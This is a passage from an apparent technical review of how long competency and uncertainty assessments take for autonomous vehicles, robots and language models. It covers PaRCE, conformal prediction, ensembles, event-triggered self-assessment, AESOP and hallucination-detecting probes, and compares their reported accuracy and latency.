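To test the measure, the TNO researchers trained a trajectory planner, which chooses a car's path, on data from Singapore and ran it on data from Boston. The planner's errors were slightly smaller where competence was higher. The correlations were statistically significant but ranged from −0.09 to −0.10, so competence accounted for about 1% of the variation in errors. That is far too weak a relationship to use for deciding when a driver should take over. The share of paths that ended more than two metres from the correct point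 even rose as competence increased from its lowest level to the middle of its range.

*What Did I Learn?* says that the graph database is suitable for real-time analysis but reports no query times. Its scenes came already parsed from NuPlan, a public driving dataset. A moving car would first have to build the graph from its sensor data, which takes time and can introduce errors.

### Multiplying confidence by familiarity

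Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, do produce a probability, and they report how long it takes. Their method estimates the chance that an image classifier's answer is correct. Many classifiers already give a probability for each possible label, known as a softmax score, but it assumes that the image resembles the training images. If D stands for that resemblance, then:

P(correct) ≥ P(correct and D) = P(correct, given D) × P(D)

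The softmax score is an estimate of the first factor. For P(D), Pohland and Tomlin train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the training images and then reconstruct them. An unfamiliar image usually comes out badly. They measure the typical reconstruction error for each label on images held back from training, and convert the error for a new image into a probability that it is familiar. The complete score is:

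score = p_max × Σ p_c × P(D, given label c)

Here p_c is the softmax score for label c, and p_max is the highest such score. Suppose a classifier gives "smooth ground" 90% and "crater edge" 10%. Based on the reconstruction error, the image has a 40% chance of being familiar if the first label is right and a 20% chance if the second is. The overall chance that the image is familiar is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 38%, and the score is 0.9 × 0.38 = 34%, compared with 90% from the classifier alone.

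The formula treats every unfamiliar image as a failure, so the score can be too low when the classifier handles unfamiliar images well. Pohland and Tomlin adjust the score until its average matches the classifier's accuracy on familiar images. This does not ensure that the classifier is right 34% of the time on unfamiliar images that score 34%.

They compared PaRCE with 11 other methods on lunar scenes, German speed-limit signs and photographs of a park. Each test set included something absent from training: human structures on the moon, a 20 km/h sign and the area around a pavilion. Some of the results are below, with the three datasets in that order:

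| Method | Seconds per image | AUROC, right answers against wrong ones | AUROC, right answers against unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.91, 0.97, 0.67 | 0.76, 0.94, 0.69 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0002, 0.0002, 0.0002 | 0.91, 0.97, 0.87 | 0.76, 0.94, 0.56 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.019, 0.333, 0.014 | 0.83, 0.74, 0.54 | 0.87, 0.83, 0.97 |
| Ensemble | 0.067, 1.536, 0.047 | 0.93, 0.90, 0.64 | 0.79, 0.90, 0.85 |
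| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.270, 6.787, 0.203 | 0.86, 0.94, 0.41 | 0.80, 0.93, 0.62 |
| PaRCE | 0.027, 0.093, 0.023 | 0.87, 0.97, 0.58 | 0.99, 0.94, 0.98 |

Temperature scaling is a simple correction that makes softmax scores less confident. The nearest-neighbours method measures how far an image is from the training images. The softmax times probably cover only reading the score, not running the classifier, since an ensemble of a few networks could hardly take 600 times as long as one.

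PaRCE was much better than softmax at recognising unfamiliar images on the moon and in the park. On the road signs it was no better and took far longer. It was also poor at spotting ordinary mistakes in the park, scoring 0.58 against 0.87 for temperature scaling. A designer who expects mostly familiar scenes may be better off with the faster score.

The false alarms show the same pattern. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, PaRCE would also give a warning on 8%, 18% and 3% of the images that the classifier labelled correctly. To catch 95% of the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, it would give a warning on 59%, 11% and 73% of the correctly labelled images.

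At 25 metres a second, a car travels 2.3 metres in the time PaRCE took to assess a sign, 38 metres in the time the ensemble took and 170 metres in the time dropout took. Only PaRCE would be fast enough for the driver in the earlier example, who had one second for sensing, assessing and displaying combined.

An operator may also want to know which parts of an image make the model less competent. In *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) tested five ways to find these regions, using an earlier version of their score. The most obvious approach, scoring pieces of the image separately, requires one assessment per piece. Two of the five methods combined low computation times with high accuracy. One calculates how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and the other hides parts of the image and checks how well an autoencoder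 fills them in.

PaRCE's regional maps took 0.12 to 0.30 seconds to compute. They separated familiar from unfamiliar areas well in lunar scenes, with an AUROC of 0.98, but less well in park scenes, with an AUROC of 0.74. A rival method scored 0.92 on the park scenes and took 0.014 seconds. Pohland and Tomlin suspect that the software that divides each image into regions worked less well on the more complicated scenes. In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), they used the maps to steer a simulated lunar vehicle, which had far fewer collisions with unfamiliar obstacles than a vehicle without competency information.

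### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability, and the set should contain the correct answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Its two basic forms do their computation at different times.

In split conformal prediction, engineers set aside some cases with known answers before use. They might score each of 999 images by subtracting the classifier's probability for the correct label from 1. For 90% coverage, they sort the scores and take the 900th smallest. If it is 0.7, the system later includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. Selecting these labels takes almost no time once the classifier has run. The person can usually accept a single label but may need to look more closely when there are several.

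Full conformal prediction can use all of the data to train the model because it doesn't set any cases aside. But for each new image, the system has to retrain the model once for every possible label, with the image added to the training data under that label. With ten labels and a model that takes an hour to train, one image would take ten hours. Shortcuts exist for some simple models, but of the two methods, only split conformal prediction is practical for a large neural network when a person is waiting for the answer.

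Its 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. If nine cases in ten were on firm ground and the rest on rubble, the sets could contain the right answer 98% of the time on firm ground but only 18% of the time on rubble, and still average 90%. The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the ones set aside, so it no longer holds if the weather changes.

Some versions adjust the sets during use to keep up with such changes. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a study of robots that plan a path as a series of waypoints, points out that these versions need the correct answers while the robot is operating. For waypoints, a person would usually have to supply those answers, which is expensive and prone to error.

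### Running the model more than once

Other methods do most of the assessment after the image arrives. With an ensemble, engineers train several networks from different random starting points and run them all on the same image. If the networks disagree, the answer is uncertain. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which it runs on the image several times, switching off a different random selection of units each time. Repeated sampling from a language model works on a similar principle.

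Dropout is easy to add because many networks already use it in training, so engineers only have to leave it on afterward. But *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that dropout often underestimates how much the model has failed to learn, and its results depend on how many units it switches off.

In *GroupEnsemble* (2026), Yang, Popović and colleagues explain that the computing time of methods such as dropout and ensembles rises in proportion to the number of runs. General claims about which is faster are therefore unreliable. In Pohland and Tomlin's tests, dropout took about four times as long as an ensemble. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of software that outlines structures in medical images, an ensemble of five networks took about four times as long as dropout. An ensemble also needs enough memory for every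 network. *TCUQ* (2025), which compares methods for microcontrollers, marks an ensemble as "out of memory" if it does not fit on the chip.

The extra computing can improve the result. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses uncertainty to make tests on recorded data better predictors of how well a model will drive. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation with driving performance from 0.69 to 0.80. These tests don't need immediate results, so the slower ensemble may well be worth using, though it could be too slow inside the car.

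Several newer methods are designed to obtain similar information from a single run. One is GroupEnsemble, which Yang and colleagues developed for object detectors. These systems locate objects as well as identify them, and a detector can assign high confidence to having found a pedestrian but low confidence to where the pedestrian's outline ends. In Yang and colleagues' detector, one part analyses the image and another searches that analysis for objects. GroupEnsemble runs the analysis once, then runs several independent searches in parallel. If the analysis took 40 milliseconds and each search took 10, five complete runs would take 250 milliseconds, but one analysis and five searches would take at most 90.

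Yang and colleagues report that GroupEnsemble performed about as well as dropout on street scenes and everyday photographs. Combining the two methods gave better results than an ensemble on several measures, with a fraction of the computation.

Evidential learning trains a network to give its uncertainty along with its answer. *ELLIPSE* favours this approach for robots, arguing that running a network repeatedly takes too long, but engineers must train the network differently from the start. SCOD, the method in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), works with a network that is already trained. Before use, it builds a compact summary of which changes to the network's internal weights would alter its answers on the training data. During use, it checks whether the answer to a new image depends on weights that the training data did little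 to determine. The study reports that SCOD detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as existing methods, with less computing.

*RangeAD* (2026) records the normal range of a network's internal signals and checks whether a new input produces signals outside it. On time-series data, this took 0.013 seconds, compared with 0.07 to 0.88 seconds for three other methods that each needed a separate model.

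Measured run times depend on the hardware and on when timing starts. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) reports timing a detector on a Jetson Nano, a small low-power computer that many robots use. The researchers ran 1,000 images from a memory card and turned off automatic clock-speed adjustments. They loaded and resized each image before timing started, so the measurements leave out time that a robot would also have to spend.

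*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) compares ways to detect that a robot is failing at a task. It measures AUROC and latency on a workstation graphics card, and how much of the task has passed when the monitor first detects the failure. The last measure is closest to what an operator needs.

### Inputs unlike the training data

In Pohland and Tomlin's results, PaRCE recognised unfamiliar scenes better than the methods that do more computing during use, although its autoencoder was fully trained beforehand. These results only partly support the main objection to doing the work in advance, which is that an assessment built from past data will fail on unfamiliar inputs, where people most need it. Running more networks in an ensemble may not help if they all learned from the same images, because they may all make the same mistake with high confidence.

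Pohland and Tomlin also altered familiar images by changing their brightness, contrast, colour saturation, sharpness or noise. They then tested whether each method gave higher scores to changes that left the classifier accurate than to changes that made it inaccurate:

| Method | AUROC, lunar scenes | AUROC, road signs | AUROC, park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
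| Ensemble | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| PaRCE | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The nearest-neighbours method did very well on unfamiliar parts of the park (AUROC 0.97) but no better than guessing on altered park images. It did much worse than guessing on the road signs, because it usually gave higher scores to the images that the classifier got wrong. Good results on one kind of unfamiliar input are therefore poor evidence that a method will work on another kind.

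PaRCE performed best in this test, but its developers chose the datasets and the alterations. To catch 95% of the images with the most harmful alterations, it would also have given false alarms on 68% to 77% of the images with harmless ones.

The results for the TNO measure support the objection more strongly. It was tested on a real change of city, and its scores had almost no relation to the planner's errors. The BAE study reports no comparable test because all its images came from one simulator.

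Engineers can also wait for evidence from several inputs before deciding that conditions have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares this approach with checks on individual images. The individual checks were immediate but separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately well, and many had high false alarm rates. Methods that compared whole batches could detect a shift effectively once they had enough images. Collecting a batch of 500 images would take about 83 minutes if a new image arrived every ten seconds.

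## Robot trials: a fast check that triggers a slow assessment

Software can estimate a robot's chance of finishing a task by simulating the rest of the task many times and counting how often the robot succeeds. These simulations may take longer than the task itself, so roboticists have tried event-triggered assessment, in which the simulations start only when a fast check triggers them.

### Why predicting a whole task takes so long

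According to Israelsen and colleagues, the computing time for such a prediction is of the order:

N × T

N is the number of simulated runs and T is the largest number of steps in a run. If searching a building takes 600 steps and a computer simulates each step in a millisecond, 100 runs take a minute. Harder tasks tend to take more steps, and they tend to need more runs for a reliable estimate because their outcomes vary more. Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs for one typical journey by their delivery truck.

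Predicting the outcome is one part of Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, their framework for assessing competency. It has five factors, which for the truck would be:

- Alignment with user intent: has the software understood what the dispatcher wants, such as how much risk to accept for a faster delivery?
- Model and data validity: do the software's assumptions about the roads and the thieves match what happens?
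- Solver quality: does the route planner find good plans with the computing power it has?
- Expected outcome: will the plan probably lead to an acceptable result?
- Historical performance: how did earlier deliveries go, including those by other trucks?

Israelsen and colleagues explain in detail how to compute solver quality and expected outcome. For solver quality, they ran a strong but slow planner on 341 randomly generated road networks, then trained neural networks to predict how well that planner would do on other road networks. This work is done before use, so during use the truck only has to simulate its own planner and compare the results with the prediction.

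The outcome score can mislead a dispatcher who sees no other score. In one example, every simulated delivery went badly because the planner had not finished its calculations, not because of the road network. The outcome score was correctly at its minimum, but a dispatcher who also saw the solver quality score could have given the planner more time instead of cancelling the delivery.

### Turning simulated runs into a score

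Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, used a version of the outcome factor called Generalized Outcome Assessment (GOA). A user first sets a standard, such as finishing a drive within 60 seconds. The software simulates the drive several times, ranks the outcomes by how desirable they are, and calculates two averages:

U = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), over outcomes that meet the standard

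L = Σ (z* − z) P(z), over outcomes that miss it

Here z is an outcome's place on the scale of desirability, z* is the standard and P(z) is the share of simulated runs with that outcome. U is large when the robot often beats the standard by a wide margin, and L is large when it often misses by a wide margin. The score is:

GOA = U / (U + L)

This is the same as applying the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the logarithm of U / L. The formula in the 2024 study omits the logarithm. Without it, the score could never fall below 0.5, yet the study reports scores close to zero. Israelsen and colleagues include the logarithm but rescale the score to run from −1 to 1.

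Suppose z is the number of seconds to spare, so z* is 0, and the software simulates ten drives. Six finish with 10 seconds to spare, three finish with 2, and one finishes 20 seconds late. Then U is 0.6 × 11 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.5, L is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the score is 0.79. If the late drive had been 60 seconds late, L would be 6 and the score would be 0.56.

Nine in ten drives finished on time in both cases, but Conlon and colleagues' label for the operator would change from "very good confidence" to "fair confidence". GOA is therefore not a probability of success, and counting successes alone can't test its calibration. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a variant that ignores the size of each margin. On the same scale from 0 to 1, it would give 0.9 in both cases, the share of drives that finished on time.

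How late a task finishes may matter to an operator, so including it in the score is reasonable. But frequent small delays can produce the same score as a rare disaster. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different sets of outcomes can have the same score.

Another weakness is that Conlon and colleagues simulated only ten drives for each assessment. If a robot really has a 10% chance of being late, all ten simulated drives will finish on time in about 35% of assessments, and the score will then be a perfect 1.

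### Measuring surprise

The cheap check uses the surprise index, which measures how well an observation fits a prediction. It is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed:

SI(e) = Σ P(x), over all outcomes x for which P(x) < P(e)

An index of 1 means that nothing was more likely than what happened, and an index near 0 means that almost everything was. Suppose the simulations predict that the robot will be 4 metres from the start after 20 seconds, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 metre:

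| Measured distance | Surprise index |
|---|---|
| 4 metres | 1.00 |
| 4.5 metres | 0.62 |
| 3 metres | 0.32 |
| 2 metres | 0.05 |

The software has already run the simulations and stored their predictions, so it only has to look up a prediction and compare it with a measurement. When it monitors several quantities, such as the robot's position along three axes, it uses the smallest index. Conlon and colleagues call the result Model Quality Assessment and use it as the framework's factor for model validity.

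Even a perfect model causes some false triggers. If the threshold is 0.05, the index for a single quantity falls below it in 5% of checks by chance. With one check a second, a 60-second drive would have three false triggers on average. They would probably come in clusters, since a robot that is unusually far ahead at one moment is likely to be ahead a second later.

### The algorithm line by line

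Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, set out the whole procedure in 16 lines. The first five run before the task starts:

1. Take in a model of the world, the task, the standard for each outcome and the surprise threshold.
2. Simulate the task from its starting point.
3. Store the predictions for every time step.
4. Calculate GOA from the predictions.
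5. Report the score to the operator.
6. During the task, repeat the remaining lines at every time step.
7. Measure the current state, such as the robot's position.
8. Look up the stored prediction for this moment.
9. Calculate the surprise index of each monitored quantity and keep the smallest.
10. Compare that index with the threshold.
11. If it is at or below the threshold, simulate the rest of the task from the current state.
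12. Replace the stored predictions with the new ones.
13. Calculate a new GOA score.
14. Report the new score to the operator.
15. If the index is above the threshold, skip lines 11 to 14.
16. Continue to the next time step.

Line 9 can detect changes only in quantities the designers chose to monitor. If they chose only position, a failing battery would cause no surprise until the robot slowed down.

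Line 11 depends on the model of the world. Suppose the robot slows down on sand that its sensors cannot recognise. The check detects that it is behind schedule, but the new simulation still uses a firm floor for the rest of the route, so the new score may be far too high. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the robot can detect and understand obstacles, and suggest that a supervisor could provide information that the sensors miss.

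The same check can also trigger a reassessment that raises the score when the surprise is a good one, such as somebody having cleared rubble from the route. The supervisor may then be able to leave the robot to work alone.

### A simulated delivery

The 2023 study tested the algorithm on a simulated vehicle that had to deliver cargo to any one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the vehicle, and too many hits ended the delivery. Dust, which often lay near craters, made its movements erratic. The vehicle could see ten squares in every direction. The check monitored how many craters and patches of dust were in view, so it could trigger a reassessment before the vehicle reached them.

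Conlon and colleagues compared three ways to choose a destination: at random, by the highest GOA score at the start, or by the highest score with event-triggered updates. The vehicle attempted 100 deliveries under each condition. When the obstacles stayed in place, both versions of GOA led to significantly more deliveries than random choice but did not differ significantly from each other. When the obstacles moved at the tenth time step without the vehicle's knowledge, the event-triggered version did significantly better than both alternatives.

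In another test, the researchers added obstacles partway through a task and later removed them, or did the reverse. Over 100 runs of each sequence, the reported confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier.

These results support updating an assessment when conditions change, but the test setup was favourable. The assessment model was an exact copy of the simulated world except for obstacles the vehicle had not yet seen. The software also chose the destinations, so the study did not test whether a person could use the scores.

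### From simulation to a real robot

In the 2024 study, Conlon and colleagues tested the check on a small wheeled robot, first in a simulator and then in a laboratory. In one condition, the model included an area of rough ground on the route. In the other two, the model left out either the rough ground or an obstacle that blocked the path. The laboratory used sandbags for the rough ground and a cardboard box for the obstacle. Each condition had 20 runs in each setting, and the average surprise index was:

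| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path, missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The check clearly distinguished the conditions in both settings, but the real sandbags caused much less surprise than the simulated rough ground. An average of 0.60 also does not show how often the index fell low enough during a drive to trigger a reassessment.

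The accurate model's average index values, near 0.9, suggest that its predicted range was much too wide. If the predictions had been as variable as the robot's real movements, the average would have been at most 0.5. An overly wide range makes false triggers rare but also delays real ones.

The simulations that tested different thresholds used a minimum variance equivalent to a standard deviation of 1 metre. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot would have to be about 2 metres from its predicted position to trigger a reassessment. If it should be moving at 0.2 metres a second but is stuck, the gap would reach 2 metres after about 10 seconds.

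In those simulations, the robot drove across unexpected rough ground and then towards an unexpected wall. The runs used seven thresholds from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0 meant a single assessment before the drive, while a threshold of 1 was much like reassessing at every step. Higher thresholds made the trigger more sensitive. They reduced the error in the reported scores (r = −0.75) but increased the share of the task spent on assessment (r = 0.86).

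Here "error" means the difference between the latest reported score and the score a full assessment would have given at that moment. It measures how out of date the reported score was, so a low error does not show that the scores correctly predicted whether the robot would finish on time.

### What each assessment cost

The cheap check took 0.003 seconds on average, and the full assessment took 46.17 seconds, about 15,000 times as long. These times come from the simulations, which ran on a desktop computer. For a 60-second drive with one check a second, leaving out the assessment before the start, the computing times would be:

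| Method | Full assessments | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess every second | 60 | 2,770 seconds (46 minutes) |
| Event-triggered, two surprises | 2 | 92.5 seconds |
| Event-triggered, no surprises | 0 | 0.2 seconds |

The first two totals are approximate because assessments late in the drive have less left to simulate. Even so, the trigger would save about 97% of the computing time on a drive with two surprises.

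An engineer could start a new assessment every second by running about 47 computers in parallel, but each assessment would take just as long, so its result would describe the robot's situation 46 seconds earlier. If the robot kept driving, only the assessments that began in the first 14 seconds would finish before the drive ended.

The experiments' 60-second target applied to driving time and excluded the time spent on assessments. A robot that drove for 50 seconds and stopped for two assessments would meet the target, although its supervisor would have waited 142 seconds. The reported scores therefore described the chance of reaching the goal within the driving-time limit, without accounting for the supervisor's total wait.

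Simulations that need less computation might help. Israelsen and colleagues cite work by McGinley on reusing and adding to earlier simulated runs instead of starting again. Conlon and colleagues consider it an open question whether this would work on real robots in changing surroundings.

The best threshold also depends on the task. Conlon and colleagues suggest a sensitive trigger for a Mars rover and a less sensitive one for a food-delivery robot, which should not keep stopping for unnecessary reassessments.

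### A demonstration with a supervisor

Conlon and colleagues also ran ten demonstrations in which a supervisor could take over the real robot. They set the threshold at 0.05 and the target at 100 seconds, this time including assessments. Each demonstration went as follows:

1. The robot set off with a high score, and someone placed a box in its path.
2. The camera detected the box, the software added it to the model, and the robot stopped.
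3. The robot fell behind its predicted position, which triggered a full assessment.
4. The display showed "very bad confidence", and the supervisor steered the robot around the box.
5. The supervisor returned control, and the software ran another assessment.
6. The display showed "very good confidence", and the supervisor let the robot drive to the goal.

The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but it is weak evidence that the scores help people. The supervisor was the study's first author, who knew how the system worked, and no supervisor did the same task without the scores. The robot had already stopped in front of the box, so an attentive supervisor might have noticed the problem before the assessment finished. Conlon and colleagues say full studies with human participants are still necessary.

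The robot's limited skills made its competency easier to predict. Conlon and colleagues left out replanning and obstacle avoidance to keep the experiments simple, so any blocked path would make the robot fail unless it got help. A more capable robot might find a way around the box, and the simulation would have to predict whether it could. The laboratory also had cameras that provided accurate positions and tags that identified the obstacles, which a disaster zone would not have.

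### Keeping a safe way out

A 46-second assessment is usable if the robot can safely stand still for that long, but a moving drone or car may not be able to stop in time. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that accounts for this delay. A fast detector looks for unusual scenes, and a slower language model then decides whether they are dangerous. Meanwhile, the robot moves so that its safe options remain available.

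Their example is a drone approaching a rooftop to land. Its vision system may be confident, and correct, that the drone can land accurately, but landing is still a bad idea if the building is on fire. A monitor that checks only the vision system would give no warning.

Before use, engineers collect descriptions of scenes in which the robot did well. A small language model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. During use, the detector embeds a description of the current scene and compares the result with the stored embeddings. The detector reports an anomaly if even the closest stored embeddings are too different.

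In tests on written scenarios for warehouse robots, self-driving taxis and air taxis, the detector was more accurate than GPT-4 once its stored examples covered enough of the objects and situations the robot normally met. The variety of these examples mattered more than their number. A model with 110 million parameters performed about as well as models with 7 billion.

The detector can run 20 times a second on a small computer designed for robots. The written tests used a threshold that would classify 5% of normal scenes as anomalies, which at 20 scenes a second would average one false trigger a second. A drone in continuous use would need a much stricter threshold, and the detector would then miss more real anomalies.

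After an anomaly, a larger language model decides whether the robot should continue or use one of its fallback options, such as landing in a nearby field. Sinha and colleagues tested several models on unusual air-taxi scenarios, only some of which were dangerous:

| Model | Dangerous scenes caught | False alarms on harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with step-by-step reasoning | 82% | 28% |
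| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, with step-by-step reasoning | 89% | 10% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 catch many more dangers, but it takes time. AESOP allows for this delay by planning several paths at once. One continues towards the original goal, and each of the others leads to a different fallback. The fallback paths all begin with the same movements, which last as long as the language model is expected to need. The robot can follow these movements without choosing a fallback yet. In practice, this usually means slowing down.

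Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot can reach whichever fallback the language model chooses within the planned time. The proof assumes that the answer arrives before the shared movements end and that the robot moves as its model predicts.

In 500 simulated flights, a drone using the planner reached the chosen fallback every time. The success rate was 23% for a planner that kept fallback paths ready but ignored the delay, and 15% for one that looked for a path only after learning of the danger. The drone averaged about 2.5 metres a second in an example flight, so it did not succeed by hovering all the time.

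The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer, a figure from another study. Sinha and colleagues' own measurements were much longer:

| Component | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Finding objects in the camera image | 0.025 |
| Embedding the description (110 million parameters) | 0.028 |
| Planning the paths | 0.023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with step-by-step reasoning | 3.10 |
| GPT-4, with step-by-step reasoning | 18.88 |

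GPT-4 took more than 12 times as long to answer as the simulation allowed, and even GPT-3.5 took twice as long as allowed. In GPT-4's mean response time of 18.88 seconds, a drone flying at 2.5 metres a second travels 47 metres. The guarantee also requires an upper limit on the delay, not an average. A delay two standard deviations above GPT-4's mean would be about 27 seconds, but the simulated drone planned only four seconds ahead. Newer models may be faster, but an unreliable network connection could still delay an answer.

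The perfect result in the simulation therefore supports the planning method, but not the whole system with GPT-4. The simulation also tested only whether the drone reached the fallback that the language model chose. If GPT-4 missed 11% of dangers, as it did in the written test, the drone would still ignore those dangers.

A slow assessment is less of a problem when the robot has a safe place to wait. In their experiments with a real drone, Sinha and colleagues included a holding zone where it could hover. A drone with enough battery can wait there for 27 seconds, but a car in fast traffic has no similar place to wait.

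### Learning what failure looks like

GOA needs a simulator, and AESOP needs examples of normal operation. Another approach is to train a detector on recordings of the robot succeeding and failing. Conlon and colleagues object that examples of failure may be difficult or impossible to collect in many real applications. Collecting them would be especially difficult for a robot that learns a new task every week, if each task needed its own set.

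*SAFE* (2025) tries to avoid this by training one detector for many tasks. It works with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. These models often perform poorly on new tasks without further training. The researchers found that a model's internal signals indicate success or failure in similar ways across tasks. They trained the detector to convert those signals into a single score for the likelihood of failure, then tested it on tasks not in its training data.

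This approach does most of its computation before use. The detector reads signals that the robot's model already produces, so it need not simulate the rest of the task or wait for a language model to reason. The tests covered three robot models, OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST, in simulation and on real robots. *SAFE* reports the best trade-off between accuracy and detection time among the methods it compared.

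A detector can become more accurate simply by waiting. If a robot arm is going to drop a cup after 20 seconds, an alarm at 19.9 seconds counts as a correct detection but comes too late for anyone to act on it. Detection rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing how much time remained between the alarm and the failure.

False alarms also depend on how often the detector runs. If each check independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 checks would produce at least one in 63% of successful runs. Engineers can avoid this by setting the threshold for whole runs, using conformal prediction, which *SAFE* also uses. For example, they could record the highest failure score in each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new successful run would then have at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm.

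As with other uses of conformal prediction, the limit on false alarms may not hold on an unfamiliar task, where the robot's normal scores may be higher or lower. Good results on some unseen tasks therefore do not guarantee the same false alarm rate on the next one. Engineers could reset the threshold using successful runs of the new task, but the robot would have no reliable alarm while they recorded those runs.

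## Measured costs of assessing language models and software agents

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to run again for each one, so asking the same question again takes about as long as the original answer did. If an answer takes 4 seconds, sampling ten more takes another 40 seconds in sequence, or about 4 seconds with enough hardware to write them all at once. Either way, the ten samples use ten times the computation of the original answer.

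More hardware doesn't speed up every check. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can reflect on its answer only after writing it, and suggests showing the answer first and the confidence slightly later. This would work if people read the answer before acting on it.

Suppose a model takes 0.2 seconds to read a question and 3.8 seconds to write an answer of 190 tokens. The main kinds of assessment would be ready at roughly these times:

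| Assessment | Ready after | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question alone | 0.2 seconds | Almost none |
| Probe on the answer as it appears | Token by token | Almost none |
| Confidence stated in 10 more tokens | 4.2 seconds | 5% |
| Confidence stated after 100 tokens of reflection | 6 seconds | 50% |
| Ten more answers, written alongside the first | Just over 4 seconds | 10 times |
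| Ten more answers, written one after another | 44 seconds | 10 times |

### Comparing the meanings of several answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect "confabulations", which are wrong answers that the model makes up arbitrarily. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the calculation:

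1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Use another language model to group answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

If seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

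According to Kossen and colleagues, generating several answers takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating one. Comparing the answers takes more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers need up to 45 comparisons and twenty need up to 190. The study reduces the computation by using a Bayesian estimate of the entropy.

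As with an ensemble, all ten answers may share the same mistake, such as naming Sydney, and the entropy would then be 0.

### Reading the model's internal signals

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. This takes a few thousand multiplications per token, while a large model needs billions to generate each token.

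Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict from a single answer whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training the probes requires sampling answers before use, but nobody has to mark them as right or wrong. The probes added almost no computation during use, though they were less accurate than sampling.

Later probes locate errors within an answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained theirs to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them:

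1. They had models write long answers to thousands of factual questions.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with access to web search, checked the names, dates and other details in each answer and marked those it could not support.
3. They trained a probe to predict these marks from the activations at each token.
4. During use, the probe scores every token, and the highest score within a name or date becomes the score for the whole item.

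They also trained a version with adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model. The AUROC results for Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, were:

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
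| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it needs only one answer. On trivia and long answers it did at least as well as semantic entropy, so the extra samples that semantic entropy uses added little there. The probes did better on all four kinds of text with a fraction of the computation. However, they were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from several models, while the entropy methods need no training.

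The adapters can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this by adding a penalty during training. On a smaller model, the penalty kept the AUROC at 0.89 and left general performance about the same.

Even the best probes caught only about 70% of invented items in long answers when they also flagged 10% of the genuine ones. At those rates, a reader of an answer with 40 genuine items and 10 invented ones would see 11 highlights, 4 of them false alarms, and 3 invented items would not be highlighted. The highlights are useful to someone who intends to check the highlighted items, but risky for someone who takes the rest as verified.

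These accuracy figures are also uncertain because the labels contain errors. When the researchers inserted mistakes into Wikipedia passages, the labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

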